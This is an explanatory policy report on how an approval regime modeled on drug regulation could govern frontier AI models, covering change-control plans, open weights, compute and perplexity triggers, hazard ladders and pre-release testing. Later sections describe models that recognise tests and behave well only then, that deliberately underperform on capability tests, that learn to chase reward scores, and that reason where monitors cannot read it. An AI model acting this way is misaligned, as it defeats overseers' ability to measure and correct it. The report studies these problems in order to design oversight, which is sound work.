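**A company and its regulator can agree on changes in advance.** The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the maker of an AI-enabled device include in its application a plan for future changes. The plan describes the changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission for each. Heron's plan could cover weekly corrections and retraining by customers, as long as each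 new version passes agreed tests.

An approval law could require a new application whenever a change to a model significantly increased one of the dangers the law covered. The EU has a code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires a full risk management process before the release of a new high-risk model or a significant update, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

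| Change to Heron | Approval needed under the computation rule? | Under the advance plan? | Under the risk rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly corrections | No | No, if they pass the agreed tests | No, unless their effects add up |
| Further training by the developer | No, because the original developer does it | Yes | Yes |
| Web browsing and running programs | No, because there is no training | Yes | Probably |
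| Retraining on laboratory data | No, because it uses too little computation | No, if it passes the agreed tests | Yes, if it makes Heron more useful for biological weapons |
| Team of 500 copies | No, because there is no training | Yes | Probably |

The computation rule is the easiest to apply, but it would not require approval for any of the five changes. To trigger it, an outside company would have to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is enough to bring an entirely new model into the *Certified Safe* process. The rule suits its purpose in Europe, which is to spare small companies the duties of a provider, but it would be a poor way to decide when a model needs another safety review.

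The advance plan handles frequent updates better, provided the regulator compares each version with the one it approved rather than with last week's. If the plan let a dangerous ability rise by 1 percent a week, that ability could be 68 percent higher after a year. The risk rule is the most relevant to safety, but someone has to test each change to know whether it needs approval. The best arrangement would probably use an advance plan for routine corrections and the risk rule for everything else.

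All three rules are limited in cases like the team of 500 copies, because the developer and the regulator might both be unaware that the team exists. The original approval could forbid such uses, and the developer could watch for them on its own servers.

### Why approval of open weights cannot be undone

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the model, because anyone can then run a private copy and remove the safeguards. If a regulator later revoked the model's approval, existing copies would keep working.

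Approving open weights therefore means accepting the risk from every version that other people can make. The regulator would have to estimate what a skilled group with a realistic budget could turn the model into, and allow for better methods that someone might invent later. Researchers are developing ways to make harmful modification harder, but Carpenter and Ezell leave open how well these defenses will work.

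Open models also let outsiders study them without the developer's permission, and the European Commission says they support research and innovation. The EU exempts many open models from some documentation duties, but not those that present systemic risks. It presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations present such risks.

For a frontier model, a regulator could first approve use on the developer's servers and then, after several months of experience, decide whether to allow release of the weights. The delay would burden people who need to run the model privately, but it would let the regulator reverse its first decision.

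### Which company is responsible

Drug law makes one company, called the sponsor, responsible for each application, even if another company discovered the compound. The developers of frontier models are few and well known. But a different company often builds the product that people use, and its choices about monitoring and safeguards affect the risk. That company may have less expertise than the developer and no access to confidential details about the model.

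The FDA's discussion paper suggests that model developers could voluntarily file that information with the agency, which would keep it confidential, according to MedTech Dive. Device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. A frontier regulator could make such files compulsory and require a named sponsor for every high-risk use.

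### Harms that a regulator can count

Drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for. Many medicines strain the liver, for example, so researchers have developed ways to measure liver damage and know what it can lead to. They can recognize a case, count the cases in a trial and estimate how likely the damage is.

Carpenter uses a simple insurance model to show what a regulator needs to know. The total harm by time *t* is the sum of the costs of all the events so far:

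X(t) = Y<sub>1</sub> + Y<sub>2</sub> + … + Y<sub>N(t)</sub>

Here N(t) is the number of events and each Y is the cost of one event. If events happen at a steady rate, expected harm is the expected number of events times their average cost. Trials and medical records provide both figures for liver damage, but nobody has good figures for an AI catastrophe. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of one between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and its cost between $1 billion and $1 trillion. The expected harm is then between $1,000 and $1 billion a year, and that range is too wide to guide a decision.

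In what economists call Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. With frontier AI, even the list may be incomplete. Bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had a similar weakness, because even their bad scenarios underestimated the damage that falling house prices could do.

Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology", in which people and AI models describe disasters that have not yet happened, as military planners do in war games. They might work out how an AI system could take over a power grid and what damage that would do. Doctors also had to describe poisonings before they could count them. Carpenter warns against adopting the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world, and says regulators should also consider how people would respond to the disaster. These exercises could produce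 a better list of dangers, but the probabilities would still be largely guesswork.

### Harm to people who never used the model

If a drug causes harm, it mostly harms the person who takes it. That person can agree to join a trial, and a doctor can judge whether the likely benefit justifies the risk. A frontier model can harm people who have never used it, such as hospital patients if it helps someone attack the hospital's computers. A developer could get informed consent from everyone in a limited release and still endanger the rest of the public. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in the tests that led to the July 2026 break-in.

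This also makes it harder to weigh risks against benefits. Suppose a model gives 10 million users a benefit worth $100 each, or $1 billion in total, but has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that costs other people $50 billion. The expected loss is $500 million, so a simple comparison favors approval, even though the users get all of the benefit and other people bear all of the risk. The patients who take a drug usually receive most of its benefits and bear most of its risks.

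Some biological medicines could spread disease to people other than the patient, but specialists usually know at least some of the warning signs. The FAA's limit on expected casualties from commercial space launches is a better precedent for AI, because it protects people who gain nothing from the launch. An AI regulator could set a similar limit on danger to non-users that would apply however much users benefited. The regulator would still need a credible estimate of that danger.

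### Tests that happen out of sight

A drug trial would be hard to hide from the FDA because it involves hospitals, patients and outside statisticians. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers without involving anyone else, and could leave a bad result out of its application. Banks operate under much closer supervision, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

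A law could require developers to register each important safety test before running it, so that officials would notice a missing result. Outside evaluators working at the company could check the records. Neither step would ensure that the tests measure the right things.

Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish their research once a drug is on sale. By 2013, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies of drugs approved in 2008. For drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, more than 7 in 10 follow-up commitments and reports were late by the end of 2020. Any plan to approve an AI model on weak evidence and study it more closely afterward could run into the same problem. The FDA is considering such an approach for generative AI devices, although Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to use it in practice.

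### Hidden training and foreign developers

An unapproved medicine is hard to sell in the United States, partly because insurers pay only for recognized treatments. AI has no equivalent check, but a frontier training run needs a lot of equipment. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days. The data center's owner would know about a run this large, and a regulator could look for it in records of chip sales or electricity use.

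Modifying an existing model is much easier to hide. At the same speed, eight chips, which fit in a single server, can finish a retraining job of 10<sup>21</sup> operations in less than four days. Tracking computation can therefore reveal someone training a new frontier model but not someone removing the safeguards from published weights. More efficient algorithms will also make large training runs easier to hide. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by half each year, a run that needs 32,000 chips today would need 4,000 three years from now.

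The EU relies first on developers to report themselves. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or of learning that it will. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. A dishonest developer could still stay silent, so a regulator would also need information from data centers. Carpenter suggests that rival companies could also watch each other.

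A regulator that detects a training run abroad may have no power to stop it. Carpenter and Ezell warn that looser rules abroad could attract developers, and that some foreign governments may sponsor developers of their own. The risk was already apparent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1.

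If a regulator permanently blocked an American model with a lead of that size, the public might still face a similar foreign model four months later. A national veto would delay this kind of danger rather than prevent it, though the delay could be valuable if companies used it to fix vulnerable software.

The EU's rules also cover foreign companies that make models available in Europe, including by offering them for download. The threat of a fine should influence a company that wants European customers, but will matter less to one that publishes its weights for free and earns nothing in Europe.

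The history of drug regulation gives some reason for optimism about international standards. European countries long had looser rules than the United States, yet they moved toward the American approach rather than the reverse. But a country can protect its patients from a dangerous drug even if its neighbors approve it. Harm from an AI model can cross borders much more easily, which makes shared minimum rules more important.

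Approval rules are easier to enforce when there are few companies, and Carpenter and Ezell suspect, though they have no proof, that approval regulation also works best then. The rising cost of frontier training tends to keep the number of developers small, but cheap adaptation and better algorithms let more organizations build powerful systems. Drug regulators also get help from doctors, whose professional standards govern how patients use medicines. Cloud companies could fill part of that role by checking who rents large numbers of chips.

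### Do the conditions have to come first?

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet. The greatest obstacles, in their view, are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. But they think it is too early to assume that these problems can't be solved.

Drug regulation also began before all six conditions were in place. Congress created something like an approval requirement for vaccines in 1902 and built up the rules for other medicines over the next 60 years. Statistics, pharmacology and clinical trials developed during the same decades. Regulation itself created some of the conditions. For example, it led companies to set up departments that kept records and dealt with officials.

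Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reporting. Officials would learn from a registration law which definitions work and how much information companies can provide. Carpenter adds that any illegal training officials detected would give them a minimum estimate of how much occurs.

Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a serious weakness in this gradual approach. A catastrophe could happen while the regulator is still learning, and some catastrophes might be impossible to recover from. They accept that the worst risks may call for stricter regulation from the start, even though regulators are least able to measure those risks.

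## How gates could tighten as measured capability rises

A regulator that is still learning could ask little of ordinary models and demand more evidence, better security and a smaller first release as models become more dangerous. It would need a trigger, which is a measurement that determines which rules apply to a model. Current laws and proposals mainly use the computation spent on training, the developer's revenue, the model's measured capability, or how far the model has advanced beyond the last one officials approved.

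### Computation and revenue

The EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10<sup>26</sup>, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). None of these laws makes a developer wait for approval, but an approval law could use the same trigger, which a developer can calculate before training starts.

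The 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold already misses some of the best models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to that post notes that the largest Claude models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

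Lawmakers set compute thresholds when companies made models more capable mainly by scaling up the first stage of training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Better algorithms have further weakened the link between training compute and capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a single run.

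Anthropic proposes lowering the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>, which McCandlish expects to affect the company more than most because it trains efficiently. The lower threshold would cover more models for a while, but if the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a tenfold cut would lose its effect in about two years.

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, because they can afford to comply. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A well-funded laboratory that sells no products would escape these duties, and so would a small company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover the laboratory but not the small company. Revenue is a reasonable basis for setting fees and routine paperwork, but low revenue is a poor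 reason to exempt a model found dangerous in testing.

### Capability, and change since the last approval

A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single score is convenient but can miss a specialized danger. A model with a mediocre overall score might still be excellent at designing pathogens, so a regulator would also need separate tests for each serious harm.

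A model's overall score depends on who calculates it. Epoch AI's index gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a lower bound of 159.3, while Anthropic's internal version of the index gives it 169.9. A law that applied to models scoring above 165 would cover Claude Fable 5 under Anthropic's calculation but not under Epoch AI's.

The fourth trigger is a large improvement over an earlier model. Small gains can add up without review across model releases, just as they can across weekly updates. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5.1 scored 174.6, which was 4.7 points above Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, another 4.8 points higher. If a rule required review after a gain of five points, neither model would qualify if officials compared it with its immediate predecessor. Fable 5.2 would need a new review if they compared it with Fable 5, the last model reviewed under this rule, because the total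 gain was 9.5 points.

| Trigger | Figures in use or proposed | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the EU and in Anthropic's proposal; 10<sup>26</sup> in SB 53, the RAISE Act and ARI's proposal | Efficiently trained models, new tools, cheap retraining |
| Developer's finances | Over $500 million in revenue in SB 53; that or $1 billion in AI research spending in Anthropic's proposal | Dangerous models from small or nonprofit developers |
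| Measured capability | Companies' own danger levels | Abilities that nobody tests for or that testers fail to bring out |
| Change since last approval | Amodei's waiting period for a "significantly more capable" model, with no number attached | A first model that is already dangerous, and harm from an unchanged model |

A regulator could use these triggers in sequence. It could identify large projects from their planned computation before they begin, then set the strictness of later gates using tests of the unfinished and finished model. Any developer whose model crossed a danger threshold would have to enter the process, however little it had spent. Small developers would need a cheap screening test so that they and the regulator could tell whether a model had crossed the threshold.

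### How companies connect capability to safeguards

Many developers already have written rules of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies. Their shared features include capability thresholds at which a model could pose severe risk, security measures for model weights, and restrictions on deployment.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level, below "Critical", at which a model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, according to a summary by the software company Future AGI (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

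Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) identifies capability levels that call for added protection. According to Future AGI, the subjects of these "critical capability levels" include cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, automated AI research and resistance to shutdown. In 2026, Google also added lower "tracked capability levels" to give earlier warning. Each critical level has a plan for reducing the risk, although Future AGI considers Google's advance commitments less concrete than Anthropic's.

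Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took its structure from biosafety. In version 2.2, from 2025, a model that crossed a capability threshold had to meet a higher AI Safety Level, which set standards for protecting the weights and preventing misuse. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3 relies more on published risk reports and less on commitments fixed in advance.

These frameworks show that developers can connect test results to specific safeguards. They are less useful for comparing companies. Google's "critical" levels mark where extra protection begins, so they are closer to OpenAI's "High" than to its "Critical".

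### A public hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy document from November 2026, would replace these private scales with a public one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards for each level. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for implementing them.

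The document uses two existing systems as models. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities by how far harm from an accident could reach, from the immediate area to the public outside the site. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, to 4, for agents such as Ebola virus, which scientists handle in full-body suits or sealed cabinets.

The nuclear scale is based first on what the material could do if the safeguards failed, and an AI scale should be too. Otherwise, a company could argue that a dangerous model belongs at a low level because it usually refuses harmful requests, even though someone could steal the weights and remove the refusals. Safeguards should instead determine how widely the company may release a model at its level.

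The nuclear and biological scales are also easier to apply than an AI scale would be. Inspectors can weigh radioactive material or identify a virus and then look up the category, but they would have to infer a model's hazard from tests that may miss it. Comparing the levels with real incidents would help for cyberattacks and loss of control, because several such incidents occurred in 2026. There is no similar record of AI-assisted attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

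Under the November document, federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities, and check whether the safeguards matched the hazard. They would deal only with national security. The document does not expressly let them block a release, so a legislature would have to add that power to turn the scale into approval regulation.

### The dispute over perplexity

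In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text and use the results to inform shared safety standards.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Researchers calculate its average error, or loss, on text it has not seen:

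L = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>, so L is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

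*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

One proposal is for developers to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers could cross a limit only after concrete progress in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of watching a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

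Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. It doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as an ordinary test, and it can give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can also measure it right after pretraining, the long text-prediction stage, before reinforcement learning begins.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own losses. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports the following figures, with capability scores on Anthropic's index:

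| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

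Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that the capability scores of open-weight reasoning models at a fixed perplexity still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

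Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost by changing the final part of pretraining or using a different training goal. Reinforcement learning might still produce an equally capable product. Customers pay for capability rather than low loss, so a company that lowered its capability score would have to weaken its product or lie about it.

A developer could hide a model's capability from a perplexity test. In an extreme example from *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a very capable model gives no probability to the letter Z, so it has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data and perhaps train the model further to recover abilities its developer had hidden.

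Honestly reported losses can also be hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 120. If one company's system divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other's into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models appear closer to any fixed limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared test set. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this particular distortion.

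The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this would be dangerous because one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behavior was less common in models with stronger pretraining, and average scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is weak, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four models to recognize a test.

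However, OpenAI has a reasonable concern that better pretraining lets a model do more work without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to improve the monitoring models too.

Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as one part of a slowdown. They warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while it was in force, and could advance very quickly if it were lifted or broken. They would prefer to restrict research into training methods as well.

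The two companies' positions are closer than their dispute suggests, since Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone. Kaplan would keep it as an early warning and add an overall capability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Staged approval could likewise treat a surprisingly low loss as a good reason to halt a model's training for review, but a high loss should never be enough to approve a finished model.

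### Worn-out tests and safety margins

A capability threshold is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and a test becomes less informative as models approach the maximum score. If one model solves 96 of 100 problems and its successor solves 98, the successor might be slightly better or far more capable, because the test has almost no hard problems left. If a few of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect model could not score 100. A regulator therefore needs harder tests in reserve and should run the old and new tests on the same models, so that it can set equivalent thresholds on the new ones.

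Developers have a reason to score low on a test that leads to stricter rules, and they could do so simply by making little effort to bring out a model's ability. Even honest testers can miss some of it. The regulator should therefore set its threshold below the point of real danger, with a margin for error:

alert score = danger score − missed ability − expected improvement before the next test − random error

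Officials might judge that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40 percent of the tasks on a 500-task hacking test. They might then subtract 7 points because users with better tools may get more out of the model than testers did, 4 points because the model may improve before the next test, and 4 points because chance affects test scores. Stricter rules would then start at 25 percent, a margin of 15 points. A larger margin would catch more dangerous models but also burden more safe ones, so officials should adjust it as they learn how much past tests missed.

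Sometimes a test can no longer rule out a capability, but nobody has shown that the model has it. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the safeguards of the third AI Safety Level, so it applied them as a precaution before release. A law could require developers to do the same in such cases, and let them return to the lower level if they produce better evidence. That evidence could come from a study that compares how well people perform a harmless substitute for a dangerous task with and without the model.

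This approach makes the developer bear the consequences of a weak test, and the developer has the most to gain from improving it. But if testing stopped advancing, every new model would reach the top level, and the scale would no longer separate them. OpenAI has already rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. To distinguish models beyond the top level, a regulator would have to compare each one with the last model it approved.

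### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below is an invented example of how these parts could fit together, and its numbers are not recommendations. It uses the hacking test above, with a second danger score of 70 percent and the same 15-point margin. A real ladder would have separate tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the worst result would decide the level.

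| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test result** | Below 25 percent | From 25 percent to below 55 percent, or Level 2 ability that tests can't rule out | 55 percent or more, or Level 3 ability that tests can't rule out |
| **Evidence required** | The developer's tests, with a sample repeated by officials | Full outside testing, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and an inspection of security | All the Level 2 evidence, plus a safety case approved before internal use and attacks by outside experts on the model's containment |
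| **Largest release allowed** | General release; open weights after a separate test of modified versions | 500 vetted organizations for 90 days, then general release on the developer's servers | 50 named employees, then 20 vetted organizations that defend important systems |
| **What sends the model back a step** | A new result of 25 percent or more, or a serious incident that the tests did not predict | A reliable way around the safeguards that remains open for 7 days, or a new result of 55 percent or more | Any unauthorized access to an outside system, or a failure of monitoring that the developer can't explain |

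Suppose a new model completes 31 percent of the tasks. It enters Level 2 even though that is below the danger score of 40 percent. The developer passes the required checks, gives the model to 500 organizations, and opens it to the public after 90 days without a serious problem.

Four months later, outside researchers connect the model to better software and its score rises to 57 percent. The model itself has not changed, but it now belongs on Level 3. The developer must end general release and restrict access to no more than 20 approved defenders while it prepares the additional evidence. If reviewers reject the safety case, those organizations lose access too.

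If the regulator had allowed open weights at 31 percent, the later result would have come too late to matter. The separate test before publishing a Level 1 model's weights therefore needs a larger margin than the test for hosted release.

A developer whose model has been restricted should regain wider release only after addressing the cause. If the cause was a flaw in its safeguards, the developer could regain general release after fixing the flaw and having outsiders try and fail to get around the fix. If the model has become more capable, the developer would instead have to meet the requirements of the higher level or show that the new result was wrong. Without these conditions, a company could wait out a suspension and release the model again with the same danger.

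## What tests before release can and cannot measure

The quality of each approval decision depends on the evidence officials have. If a model completes 31 percent of the tasks on a hacking test, the score shows some of what the model can do. It doesn't show whether the model would attack a computer without being asked, or whether its safeguards would stop a criminal from using it.

To learn whether a model *can* do something harmful, testers give it hard tasks, usually with the safeguards off, and count its successes. To learn whether it *would*, they put it in situations where it could cheat, deceive or do damage, and record what happens. To learn whether the *safeguards* work, they have people attack them, a practice called red teaming. Solid proof that a model can't do serious harm would make the other two questions unnecessary, so developers have relied heavily on arguments that their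 models can't.

### A randomized trial with beginners

The study in this field that most resembles a clinical trial tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked four hours a day in a laboratory, without an instructor, on five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

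The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the two funders and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting beginners' success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

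The interval is wide because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. By a standard formula, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled success rate would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had.

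Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

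A regulator's decision on this evidence would depend on who had to prove what. The trial would not support a refusal if officials had to show that AI gives beginners substantial help. It also would not support an approval if the developer had to show that AI less than doubles their chances, because the interval extends past two. An approval law would need to set the largest acceptable effect before the trial began. Otherwise, each side could claim that the same result supported it.

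### Were the models already out of date?

The trial began on June 26, 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out before it ended. The results appeared nearly eight months later, on February 18, 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

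The answer may have changed since then. In October 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had strong biological safeguards partly because it had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement in full. He was defending his company's safety record at the time, and one sentence about a trial is much weaker evidence than a published trial. But his statement is a reason not to rely on the reassuring figure from 2025.

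Tests on a computer are faster and give very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of practical virology knowledge, beginners with AI scored 27.7 percent and those without it scored 5.1 percent.

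Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why models' strong results on written tests might not carry over to the laboratory. Experts write the test questions, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. In the trial, models often gave incorrect information for the DNA assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Beginners may also have used the models badly, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so lack of use can't be the whole explanation.

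The sensible course for a regulator is to screen every model with written tests and run occasional laboratory trials to learn what the written scores mean in practice. A new trial for each model would finish after that model's successor was ready.

### When the thing tested can react to the test

Patients in a drug trial may feel better because they expect to, which is why researchers use placebos, but the drug itself works the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. A language model, however, receives a test as text, which may contain signs that it is a test. Evaluation awareness, the ability to detect those signs, invalidates a test only if the model then behaves differently from how it would in real use.

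A model could behave well in tests but not elsewhere without having anything like a plan to do so. Developers train models in settings that resemble tests and reward good behavior there. Carpenter and Ezell noted in 2024 that such training might lead advanced models to behave well specifically when tested, rather than in general.

The effect on a safety test can be large. If a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, then:

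measured rate of misbehavior = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognized)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognizes 90 percent of test tasks and behaves well in those. In 10,000 test tasks, officials should expect to see 1 case of misbehavior instead of 10. In 100,000, they should expect 10 instead of 100, so they would still underestimate the rate tenfold, and the larger sample would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

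A model could deliberately underperform on a capability test. Officials couldn't detect this from the score alone, because a model that lacks the ability would produce the same low score.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use, is difficult to measure. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it using records of tests that developers currently use and records of ordinary use, and found that frontier models can often tell the two apart. It also found that earlier measurements depended heavily on choices that should not matter. About 11 percent of the variation in results came from which model had produced the records of ordinary use, enough to change which models ranked as most aware. The results also depended on the question testers asked, since a question that brought out the ability in one model could make another look as if it were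 guessing. A low awareness score may therefore only reflect a poorly chosen question.

Evaluation awareness has also weakened companies' own safety arguments. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought it unlikely that the tests had missed misaligned reasoning in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, partly because the models' abilities were limited. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have undermined the tests of the model's alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

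Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

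Anthropic's August report is the kind of document a company might submit at an approval gate. In it, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also considers undiscovered severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic argues, its monitoring and other barriers would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

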